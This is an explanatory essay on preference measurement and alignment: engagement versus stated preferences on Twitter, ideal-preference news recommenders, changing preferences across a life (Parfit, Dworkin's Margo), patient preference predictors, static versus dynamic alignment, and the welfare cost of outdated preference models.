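Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves. Real users and platforms have to learn these things, so the exact thresholds are only illustrative. People do make such sacrifices, though. Some of the users Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed skipped posts on purpose.

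### Asking users which tweets they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

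The table gives the main effects from the study's 2023 preprint, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
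| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Across all topics, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, so the study does not show that they would be happier with a chronological feed. The conflict between behaviour and stated preference is clearest in politics. Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, yet users in this study wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

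The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, much of the hostility disappeared, and people's exposure to their own side did not increase.

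This third feed was an exploratory addition to a preregistered study. It had an advantage over a working platform because it used people's actual answers about the tweets it ranked, which a platform would have to predict. But the engagement ranking had supplied about half of the tweets, so the feed had few calm posts from political opponents to choose from. A quick answer after reading a tweet is also only slightly reflective, because the reader has had little time to think and has learned nothing more about the tweet's effects.

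Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform using a broader measure of what people want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users. They attribute the mismatch between the feeds and users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

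Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went further and trained recommenders to predict these answers. In the study, 898 people looked at posts of 52 news articles. For each article, they rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to, then said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used the read-now and save-for-later answers for 42 of the articles to train models that predicted the actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

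In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the same 42 posts. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to receive the article they were predicted to want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. For many people the first two were the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed. The recommender based on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to suggest an article about a celebrity paternity scandal.

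| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The first row comes from a choice between the recommended article and one that the researchers would pick at random from the ten, so 60 per cent of the people who received an ideal recommendation preferred a random article. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. This made the later ratings comparable, because they did not come only from people who had wanted to read it. On a real site, though, most of the ideal group might never have read the article that made them feel better off.

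Giving people a choice about reading the article did not change the significant results, which suggests that the benefit was not limited to people already willing to read it. The study involved only one article per person, so it can't show whether people would keep using such a service. Ratings of "likely to use again" differed by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

### Asking again after people have lived with the result

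Both experiments asked people for their opinion immediately. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to collect people's opinions of AI answers after they have had a chance to use them. Its browser extension, BITE, detects when someone asks a chatbot about a subject that may lead to action, such as travel or shopping, and asks for a rating right away. It then checks for an email on the same subject with many of the same words, such as a hotel confirmation. When one arrives, BITE shows the person the original conversation and a summary of their related browsing, then asks them to rate the answer again. The browsing record stays on the person's computer unless they agree to share it.

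Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

| Rating | Times it fell | Times it rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 |

The interviews help explain some of the changes. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently told colleagues about it, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed the policy. An immediate rating could not have included that information. In this respect, a delayed rating is closer to Railton's fully informed preference, although it adds only the facts the person happened to discover.

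The numbers are much weaker evidence. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 23% of the time. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were in the same direction, but the p-value was 0.068. That suggests the test compared people rather than individual ratings, and that only about four people had changed their minds.

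The direction of the changes may also be misleading. If most answers first received four or five points out of five, random variation would lower more ratings than it raised. It would raise more harmfulness ratings than it lowered if most of those started near the bottom of the scale. Researchers could check this by asking some people to repeat their ratings at once, and others after two days but before they had acted on the answer. An email doesn't prove that someone acted, and nearly 70% of the conversations were about homework, where a matching email may be weak evidence of how the work turned out. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also warn that hindsight, or a wish to seem critical to researchers, may have affected the later ratings. They don't claim that the later rating is the correct one.

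### Ideals, approval and impulse

The main objection to using reflective preferences as a measure of what is good for people is that even a careful answer may describe the person someone would like to be, or the one that others would admire. Ana might say that she would ideally read about pensions, and she might feel pleased with herself for saying so, yet get nothing from the article.

Some of Khambatta and colleagues' results fit this objection. People who think they should read serious articles may give them high ideal ratings and then say they feel better off for having read one, whether or not it did them any good. The study measured only the benefits people reported. Participants also enjoyed the ideal articles less, so if enjoyment is all that matters, these recommendations made them worse off.

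In the training study, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating produced an average of 65.1 points, and choosing an article for each person raised this only to 68.3. For actual preferences, personal recommendations helped about twice as much, raising the average from 52.5 to 59.1. The difference could be due to shared ideas about what people ought to read, but it could also arise because advice about money is useful to almost everyone, or because ideal preferences are harder to predict.

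The Twitter results fit the objection less well. If people mainly wanted to appear open-minded, we would expect them to ask for more tweets from their political opponents, but they asked for fewer. They could still have been seeking approval from their own side, although the survey did not show their answers to anyone on that side.

Defenders of reflective preferences reply that choices are no better a measure of preferences than what people say. What Ana watches next depends on which video starts automatically and how tired she is. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were identical. People also express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. These findings are a good reason not to treat behaviour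 as the standard for judging what people say. They are equally a reason to distrust surveys, so they do not show that the reflective answer is better.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) describes this conflict as one between "wants" and "shoulds". It suggests that systems could move towards "shoulds" by learning from behaviour over a longer period, or from people who seem to be doing well, such as safer drivers or happier users. A long record might show that Ana deletes the video app every few months, which is better evidence of her considered view than another late night spent watching videos. Learning from happier users is riskier, because what suits them may not suit her.

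Researchers could test how much Ana's answers reflect a wish for approval and how much her viewing reflects impulse. If she wants documentaries mainly to impress others, she should lose interest when her answers are anonymous and she has to pay for what she picks. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study said they would pay 35 cents more a month for the ideal recommendations, but they never had to pay it. If Ana watches clips at night on impulse, she should choose something else when she has to pick the night's videos at noon.

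Ana's noon choice is also imperfect, because she isn't tired yet and projection bias may lead her to underestimate how much she will want something undemanding by midnight. To compare her noon and midnight choices, an assistant could pick at random which one to follow each night, then ask her the next morning how she felt about the evening.

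## Which preferences count when a person changes

If Ana wants one thing at noon and another at midnight, her assistant can ask her the next morning which was better. When two preferences are years apart, it is harder to know which version of the person should decide between them. A model that still uses the earlier preference may be outdated, or it may preserve something the person meant to last. Accuracy tests don't show which is the case, because the model may describe the earlier person perfectly in both.

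### Four positions

The simplest position is that the *present preference governs*. This seems right for Ana, who wanted stews at month 0 but wants light dinners at month 6, because she will be the one eating and she has learned things since then. But if only the present counts, people can't protect themselves against a change they see coming. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. If his present preference governed, the sailors should have untied him as soon as he asked.

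Others hold that *earlier commitments can bind*. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why this is plausible for Ulysses but not for the stew. People want some desires fulfilled only if they still have them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then, and Ana's liking for stew works the same way. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want her to succeed in life, whether or not he still cares about her later, although he will soon forget her.

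Even an unconditional desire can stop giving a person much reason to act. If a man wanted to be a poet when he was young because he thought poetry supremely worthwhile, but he no longer thinks so, his old ambition gives him little reason to write poems now.

Parfit's hardest case is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

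Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it. The wife may feel that she made hers to a young man who no longer exists, so her husband can't release her from it. Parfit thought this attitude could make sense, because he held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, which can weaken over time. The husband can reply that he has twenty more years of experience and may have changed his mind for good reasons. Calling him a corrupted version of the young man assumes that the young man was right.

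A third position is that *all times count equally*. People often defend saving for old age by arguing that later wishes matter as much as present ones. Parfit pointed out that the same argument applies to past desires. Anyone who counts future desires fully but ignores past ones has accepted that timing matters.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that *times count by weight*. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group that has to make one decision. Each self $i$ gives an option a utility $u_i$, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted total:

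$$U(\text{option}) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(\text{option}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The other three positions each correspond to a particular choice of weights. In an invented version of the nobleman's case, his young self rates giving the land away 6 points above keeping it, his middle-aged self rates it 4 points below, and his old self will rate it 1 point below.

| Weights for young, middle-aged and old self | Weighted difference | Decision |
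|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (the present governs) | −4.0 | Keep the land |
| 1, 0, 0 (the commitment binds) | +6.0 | Give it away |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ (all times count equally) | +0.3 | Give it away |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | −1.1 | Keep the land |

If the two later selves share the remaining weight equally, he gives the land away whenever his young self's weight exceeds about 0.29. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set the weights, although he argues that a past self may deserve some weight because of sacrifices it made for later ones. Much of the original dispute therefore remains, since the young man and the middle-aged man would choose different weights.

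The calculation also needs a common scale. If the middle-aged man's 4 points were equivalent to 8 of the young man's, equal weights would favour keeping the land. Choices alone can't provide that scale. Ana's scores measure how consistently she chose hearty food at month 0, but not whether she cared more about dinner then than she does now. The old man's rating may also depend on what he does with the land, just as becoming a parent can change how someone judges parenthood.

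### Margo

Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses a patient who, unlike the nobleman, can't argue about which of her preferences should count. Margo was 54 and had Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her, reported that she opened her mystery novels at a different place each time and painted the same shapes day after day. He found her remarkably happy. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

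Dworkin argues that respect for Margo's autonomy requires following the directive:

1. People have *experiential interests*, which concern how their lives feel, and *critical interests*, which concern living in a way they judge to be good.
2. Critical interests matter more, and they extend to the shape of a whole life, including how it ends.
3. These interests survive when the person can no longer think about them.
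4. Respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives by their own values. Margo can no longer make decisions of that kind, so the directive remains her latest one.
5. The woman with pneumonia is the same person who signed it.
6. Withholding antibiotics therefore respects her autonomy and serves her most important interests.

Rebecca Dresser, in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), defends treatment. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

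1. Decisions about patients who can't decide for themselves should serve the interests they have now.
2. Margo no longer cares about the shape of her life, so her interests now lie in pleasure, comfort and company.
3. Antibiotics would give her more of a life she enjoys, at little cost to her.
4. The directive lacks the authority to override those interests. When Margo signed it, she couldn't know what her life with dementia would be like, and she can't reconsider it now.
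5. Her doctors should therefore treat her.

Dworkin can accept that Margo is happy and that antibiotics would help her. But he thinks her critical interests are still hers, so he rejects Dresser's first two premises if "interests" covers only what Margo can still care about. Dresser disagrees with him that critical interests take priority. She doubts that most people care so much about the overall story of their lives, and she would not let it outweigh a contented patient's welfare. She also draws on theories like Parfit's to question whether Margo is still the person who signed, but her other arguments don't depend on that doubt.

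The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska (1999) challenged Dworkin's fourth premise instead. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely enjoy them, even when they need help to act on their values. If Margo can, the directive is no longer the most recent expression of her values.

Healthy people rated life on dialysis much lower than dialysis patients did, which supports Dresser's point that people sign directives without knowing what they are refusing. This evidence matters more for some directives than others. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken. But she may have refused because she didn't want her life to end in dependence, however pleasant it felt, and her happiness would not show that she was wrong about that.

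A preference model trained on Margo's letters from before her illness might predict that she would refuse the antibiotics. One trained on her behaviour since she became ill might predict that she would accept anything that lets her go on painting. Both could be accurate, so her doctors would have to decide whether her earlier or current preferences should count before using either model.

### How well relatives predict

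Medicine usually gives priority to the preferences a person had before they changed. When patients lose the ability to decide, a surrogate, often a relative, decides for them by *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in the current circumstances if they had still been able to. The claim is that this decision is the right one.

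Surrogates often mispredict what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own stated choices in hypothetical situations. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions, surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. *I Wish I Knew*, an article on older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

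As with digital twins, the 68% accuracy figure needs comparing with a simple baseline and with how consistently patients answer. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, patients were asked twice, a month apart, whether they put longer life or comfort first, and 84 of 104 (81%) gave the same answer. Dividing 68 by 81 gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.84, although the two figures come from different patients and different questions.

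### How stable treatment preferences are

Advance directives, like substituted judgment, depend on evidence from before the patient lost capacity. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that measured how often such preferences stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. This is a count of studies, so it doesn't show that about 30% of patients change their minds. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older adults without serious illness, and preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. The nine studies that looked at changes in health found no consistent link with changes in preference.

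A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference at least once. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about seven percentage points with each additional assessment. Murali and colleagues conclude that end-of-life preferences change often and that infrequent assessments miss many of the changes.

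Noise alone could produce the same rise. If a patient's preference never changes but she gives the opposite answer one time in ten, the chance that her answers are not all the same is 18% with two assessments, 34% with four and 52% with seven, or about seven points more for each extra assessment. If preferences were gradually changing, longer gaps between assessments should also have increased the number of changes. The estimated effect was in that direction but not statistically significant, and 15 studies are too few to rule out an effect.

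The cancer study fits the same explanation. Over follow-ups of one to three months, 68% of patients gave the same answer every time. If answers differed only because of noise, the expected share, based on the one-month figure, would be about 71%.

Some changes in preference look like more than noise, because they follow events or beliefs in a way that random errors usually would not. Murali and colleagues review one study in which patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and another in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

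Noise can make a directive wrong even if the patient's underlying preference never changes. A directive usually records one answer from one day, and the patient in the example would write down the wrong choice one time in ten. A model that drew on many of her statements could reduce that error, but it could not correct a mistaken belief she expressed in all of them.

### Predictors of patients' preferences

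*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of predicting patients' preferences statistically to 2007, and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and using characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics replied that treating someone according to what similar people want does not respect that person's own values.

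In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4. It would be a language model further trained on material by or about the individual patient, such as interviews, questionnaires, health records, emails and social media. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

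The closest working system uses conventional machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in health records, and one from richer information about the person's preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate. All three, including the demographic model, predicted better than the participants' partners did, so that comparison doesn't show that personal information is necessary.

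In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, which they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

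Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of human surrogates, but GPT-4 had the easier task. It was given many recent answers to questions of the same form, while a patient's daughter may have only one conversation from years ago to go on. Synthetic patients may also be more predictable than real ones. However, newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

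Earp and colleagues also cite the interview study by Park and colleagues, which they say reached about 85% accuracy. That figure appears to be a normalised accuracy for predicting social attitudes, so it is weak evidence that a P4 would correctly predict whether someone wants a ventilator.

Researchers can't check a P4's prediction with a patient who no longer has capacity. Patients who recover may have changed, so their answers may differ from what they would have said before losing capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on competent people in hypothetical situations. They also suggest studying people close to losing capacity, using earlier data to predict the answers they give shortly before the loss and, where possible, after recovery.

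### Autonomy and outdated evidence

Starke and Ralf Jox, whose criticism Earp and colleagues discuss, object that a correct prediction is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy. They argue that a surrogate must understand and apply the patient's own reasons, which requires a close relationship with the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is helpful even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that a P4 could point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives would first have to check that the email exists, because language models sometimes invent sources, and could then judge how much it matters.

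*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's records contain relevant evidence about what they want, people can consult it without a predictor, and if the records contain none, the predictor has nothing personal to go on. This argument is strongest when the evidence is either clear or absent. Many patients instead leave scattered remarks, none decisive, in thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. A P4 would be most useful for these patients, but its predictions would also be hard to check.

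The autonomy objection is weaker if the patient can correct the prediction in advance. Earp and colleagues report other researchers' suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent to edit or approve it, perhaps with their family. The directive would then be the patient's own decision, although people may accept a plausible draft without much thought.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a different problem, warning that a model using old evidence may predict what the earlier person wanted for a future illness rather than what the future person wants. Earp and colleagues answer a similar criticism by noting that relatives also rely on old memories. A P4 could include messages from the past few weeks, while a directive may be many years old. This is a good reply to the charge that a P4 is worse than the alternatives, but it doesn't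 help when the change begins with the illness or injury itself, because there may be no messages from afterwards. *Patient preference predictors revisited* also criticises predictors for ignoring timing, relationships and the setting of care, using severe brain injury as its example.

Newer evidence isn't always better for substituted judgment. Margo's last messages before she lost capacity might reflect her considered view of dementia, or they might already show its effects. Someone has to choose when the training data end, and that choice could determine the prediction. On Dworkin's view, the right model would use only data from before the illness, because newer data could corrupt it. Dresser would consider that model outdated, even if it accurately described Margo when she signed the directive.

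### Fixed and changing wants

If Ana tells her assistant to "always order my favourite", she could mean the stew, which is her favourite when she speaks, or whatever her favourite is when the assistant places the order. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. The same ambiguity exists in the goal of aligning an AI system with what people want. *Static alignment* gives the system the wants people had when it learned them, while *dynamic alignment* has it follow their wants as they change.

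For Ana's dinners, the dynamic reading is clearly better. The choice is harder for Alice, who told her assistant to refuse requests for unhealthy food and later asked it for a burger. A statically aligned assistant would refuse, even if her health had improved and she had thought carefully about lifting the ban. A dynamically aligned assistant that followed her strongest present desire would order the burger, even though she gave the instruction for moments like this.

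Static alignment can also keep serving preferences that were never good for the user. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. If developers then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences, it may go on encouraging the patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. A dynamic assistant avoids this problem but has an incentive to change what its users want. If it has spent months soothing Alice's worries about her diet, it can't assume that her new request is free of its influence.

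Dynamic alignment doesn't have to mean obeying the latest request, because Alice's current wants may include keeping her earlier rule, even while she is hungry. The assistant could remind her of the rule and ask whether she is changing it or making an exception. Her answer would carry less weight if she had just walked past a burger restaurant, and more if she could explain what had changed since she made the rule.

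Alice could also decide in advance how difficult the rule should be to cancel. A one-day delay would give a craving time to pass, and she would miss only one burger if she had really changed her mind. The Russian nobleman needed a stronger commitment because he expected his new preference to last. That also made his arrangement more dangerous, since his wife could not have used a waiting period to tell whether he had been corrupted or had learned something.

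## The welfare cost of acting on a mistaken or outdated model

An accuracy test would count one missed burger for Alice and the loss of the Russian nobleman's estates as a single error each. *Welfare loss* captures the difference. It is how much worse off the user is with the option the model picked than with the best one available:

$$\text{welfare loss} = W(\text{best available option}) - W(\text{option the model picks})$$

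$W$ is the standard for judging how well off the user is. It can be the user's actual preference, their reflective preference (what they would prefer after thinking it over), or their experienced wellbeing (how good their life feels as they live it). The loss is never negative, and it is zero when the model picks the best option under that standard. The same choice can have different losses under different standards.

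People can get what they want without being better off. Parfit's wish for a stranger's success, for example, could come true without his ever knowing. People can also be well off without getting what they want, as Alice was when her assistant kept her content with a diet she had asked to avoid. A figure for welfare loss therefore means little unless the standard of welfare behind it is clear.

### Ana's losses

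At month 6, Ana's actual scores are 0.6 for hearty food and 1.0 for light. Each hearty dinner gives her 0.4 units less than a light one, so she loses 12 units over a month of 30 hearty dinners. By her reflective scores of 0.2 and 1.2, she loses 1.0 per dinner and 30 over the month. By the month-0 scores, which the assistant still uses, hearty food is better and she loses nothing.

These totals assume that a unit is worth the same every evening and that losses on different evenings add up. They also depend on why she still picks hearty two nights in five at month 6. If those choices are slips, light is better for her every night, but if they reflect real moods, hearty is better on those nights.

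| Welfare loss over 30 dinners at month 6, by actual preference | Her varying choices are slips | Her varying choices reflect moods |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always orders hearty | 12 | 27 |
| Assistant always orders light | 0 | 15 |
| Ana chooses each night | 5 | 0 |

The last column assumes that her liking for each dish varies from night to night in the way that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. The dish she likes better on a given night is worth an average of $\ln(e^{0.6} + e^{1.0})$, or 1.51, compared with 0.6 if dinner is always hearty.

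On either reading, the outdated model leaves Ana 12 units worse off than an up-to-date one that also orders the same dish every night. If her moods are real, even the up-to-date model leaves her 15 units worse off than choosing for herself, but if her hearty choices are slips, she does better with the up-to-date model.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions for Ana in a month, including one about a loan. One model's only mistakes are on 30 dinners, while another's only mistake is on the loan, which leaves her 20 units worse off.

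| | Accuracy | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about 30 dinners | 70% | 12 |
| Wrong about one loan | 99% | 20 |

The more accurate model does more harm. Developers who choose between models by accuracy alone would pick it.

Accuracy can also exaggerate a problem, because a model with roughly correct scores makes most of its mistakes between options that are almost equally good. If its estimate of the difference between two options is never off by more than 0.3, it can rank them wrongly only when the true difference is below 0.3, so the user never loses more than that from a single mistake. Ana's outdated model is off by 1.8, but she loses only 0.4 per dinner because her new preference for light food is weak.

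Many choices are a matter of degree, such as how spicy to make a soup. Let $x^*$ be the best level for Ana and let the model miss it by $\delta$. Welfare is flat at its peak, so a small step away from $x^*$ costs almost nothing at first, and the cost then grows with the square of the distance:

$$W(x^*) - W(x^* + \delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} k \delta^2$$

The curvature $k$ describes how sharply welfare falls on either side of the peak. With $k = 2$, an error of 0.1 lowers welfare by 0.01 units and an error of 0.5 lowers it by 0.25. The second error is five times as large but does 25 times the damage, so one large error can matter more than many small ones. The approximation works best for small errors and fails where welfare drops suddenly, as with an ingredient she is allergic to.

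### How often to ask again

The assistant can limit the loss by asking Ana what she wants now, but questions take her time. The following calculation illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

Suppose each question costs $c$ units and reveals her current preference exactly. Between questions, the assistant keeps using her last answer while her ideal level of spice drifts steadily by $d$ a month. After $t$ months the error is $dt$, and she is losing $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2t^2$ units a month. If the assistant asks every $T$ months, her average monthly cost is

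$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \tfrac{1}{2}kd^2t^2\,dt = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{kd^2T^2}{6}$$

The first term falls as the questions become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

$$T = \left(\frac{3c}{kd^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $k = 2$, $d = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, this is about 4.2 months.

Her taste might instead wander at random, moving up in some months and down in others, with a variance of $\sigma^2$ a month. The expected squared error after $t$ months is then $\sigma^2 t$, so the average monthly cost is $c/T + k\sigma^2T/4$. The cheapest interval becomes

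$$T = 2\sqrt{\frac{c}{k\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, this gives 10 months. The typical monthly step is still 0.1, but steps in opposite directions partly cancel. After ten months, a steady drift has moved her taste by 1.0 and a random one by only about 0.3.

| Months between questions | Monthly cost, steady drift | Monthly cost, random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4.2 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
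| 6 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

An assistant that does not know which kind of drift to expect could ask every six months and come close to the minimum in both cases. Waiting too long is much more dangerous if the drift is steady. (An assistant that knew the direction and speed of a steady drift could adjust for it and ask less often.)

If each of Ana's answers replaces the last one and has an error variance of $s^2$, the noise adds $\tfrac{1}{2}ks^2$ to her monthly loss however often the assistant asks, so the best interval between questions stays the same.

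When the assistant chooses between two dishes, the most useful time to ask Ana is close to the point where her favourite changes. If the difference between her scores falls steadily from +1.4 by 0.3 a month, hearty food remains the right order until about month 4.7. The assistant would learn from a question at month 3 that her preference had weakened, but that evening's order would stay the same. If it orders hearty food every night until month 6, she loses about 8 units, all of them after month 4.7. An agent like PAHF, which asks only when a request seems ambiguous, could fail to ask around the time her favourite changes.

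### Gifts chosen by other people

Ana's numbers are invented, but economists have measured what people lose when someone else chooses for them. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993), Yale students estimated how much givers had paid for the students' holiday gifts and how much the students themselves valued those gifts. Cash represents the best available option because recipients can spend it on whatever they want most. If a recipient values a $50 sweater at $30, the loss is $20 compared with receiving $50 in cash.

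In the first survey, 86 students estimated that their gifts had cost $438 on average, but said they would have paid only $313 for them. The percentage loss, calculated for each student and then averaged, was about a third. The second survey asked 58 students how much cash would be as good as each gift. Their gifts had cost about $509 on average and were worth $462 to them, and the average loss was 13%, or 16% for gifts other than cash. Waldfogel expected this difference because people ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the coffee mug owners did. Even when the loss is measured against people's actual preferences, the wording of the question can more than double the estimate.

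The second survey also recorded who gave each gift.

| Giver (number of gifts other than cash) | Value to the recipient, as a share of the price | Share exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent (15) | 62.9% | 13.3% |
| Aunt or uncle (24) | 64.4% | 20.8% |
| Sibling (49) | 86.2% | 6.1% |
| Parent (113) | 86.5% | 9.7% |
| Partner (8) | 91.7% | 0% |
| Friend (31) | 98.8% | 6.5% |

Relatives outside the immediate family did worst. They may never have known the recipient's tastes, or they may have been buying for the child they remembered. The survey can't distinguish between the two, so it shows the cost of a poor model but not of an outdated one in particular. The figure for friends is unreliable because it includes two gifts that recipients valued at more than three times the price. Such gifts are possible because givers sometimes find something the recipient didn't know about but would love,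 as an assistant might with the lentil dish.

Critics object that the questions told students to ignore sentimental value. econlife's *The Gift Giving Debate* (2019) describes an experiment in which two other economists used an auction, counted sentimental value, and found that gifts added as much as 35% in value. This finding matters a great deal for whether Christmas presents are wasteful, but less for an assistant's choices, since few people will attach sentimental value to a meal because software chose it.

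The percentages do not carry over to AI assistants. Recipients had to guess the prices, the samples were small and came from one university, and a giver can choose almost anything in a shop. An assistant usually works within a request such as "order dinner", which rules out the worst mismatches. The loss was larger when the giver was more distant from the recipient, and this finding is more useful for assistants. Some givers seem to have understood this, since about 42% of grandparents' gifts were cash or gift certificates, compared with 6% of siblings'. An assistant that knows little about Ana can do the equivalent of giving cash by letting her choose.

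### Employees who keep an old health plan

Health insurance is a closer parallel to a snapshot, because an employee who does nothing may keep last year's plan. In *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets*, a summary for LSE of his research on about 8,000 employees of one company, Handel (2014) estimates that they lost an average of $2,032 a year because the best plan for them often changed and they did not switch.

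Part of the evidence comes from comparing two groups of about 1,500 employees with nearly identical demographics. One group joined the company the year premiums for comprehensive insurance rose and had to choose a plan at the new prices. The other group had joined a year earlier, and many already had comprehensive insurance as their default. The newcomers were much less likely to choose it. The two groups probably wanted similar things from insurance, so the difference suggests that many in the earlier group kept a plan they would not have picked if they were choosing for the first time.

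Handel estimated this loss in dollars using a statistical model of employees' health risks, their dislike of financial risk and their inertia. The estimate depends on how the model treats the effort of switching plans. If an employee keeps a plan to avoid a weekend of paperwork, the time saved is a real benefit and reduces the loss.

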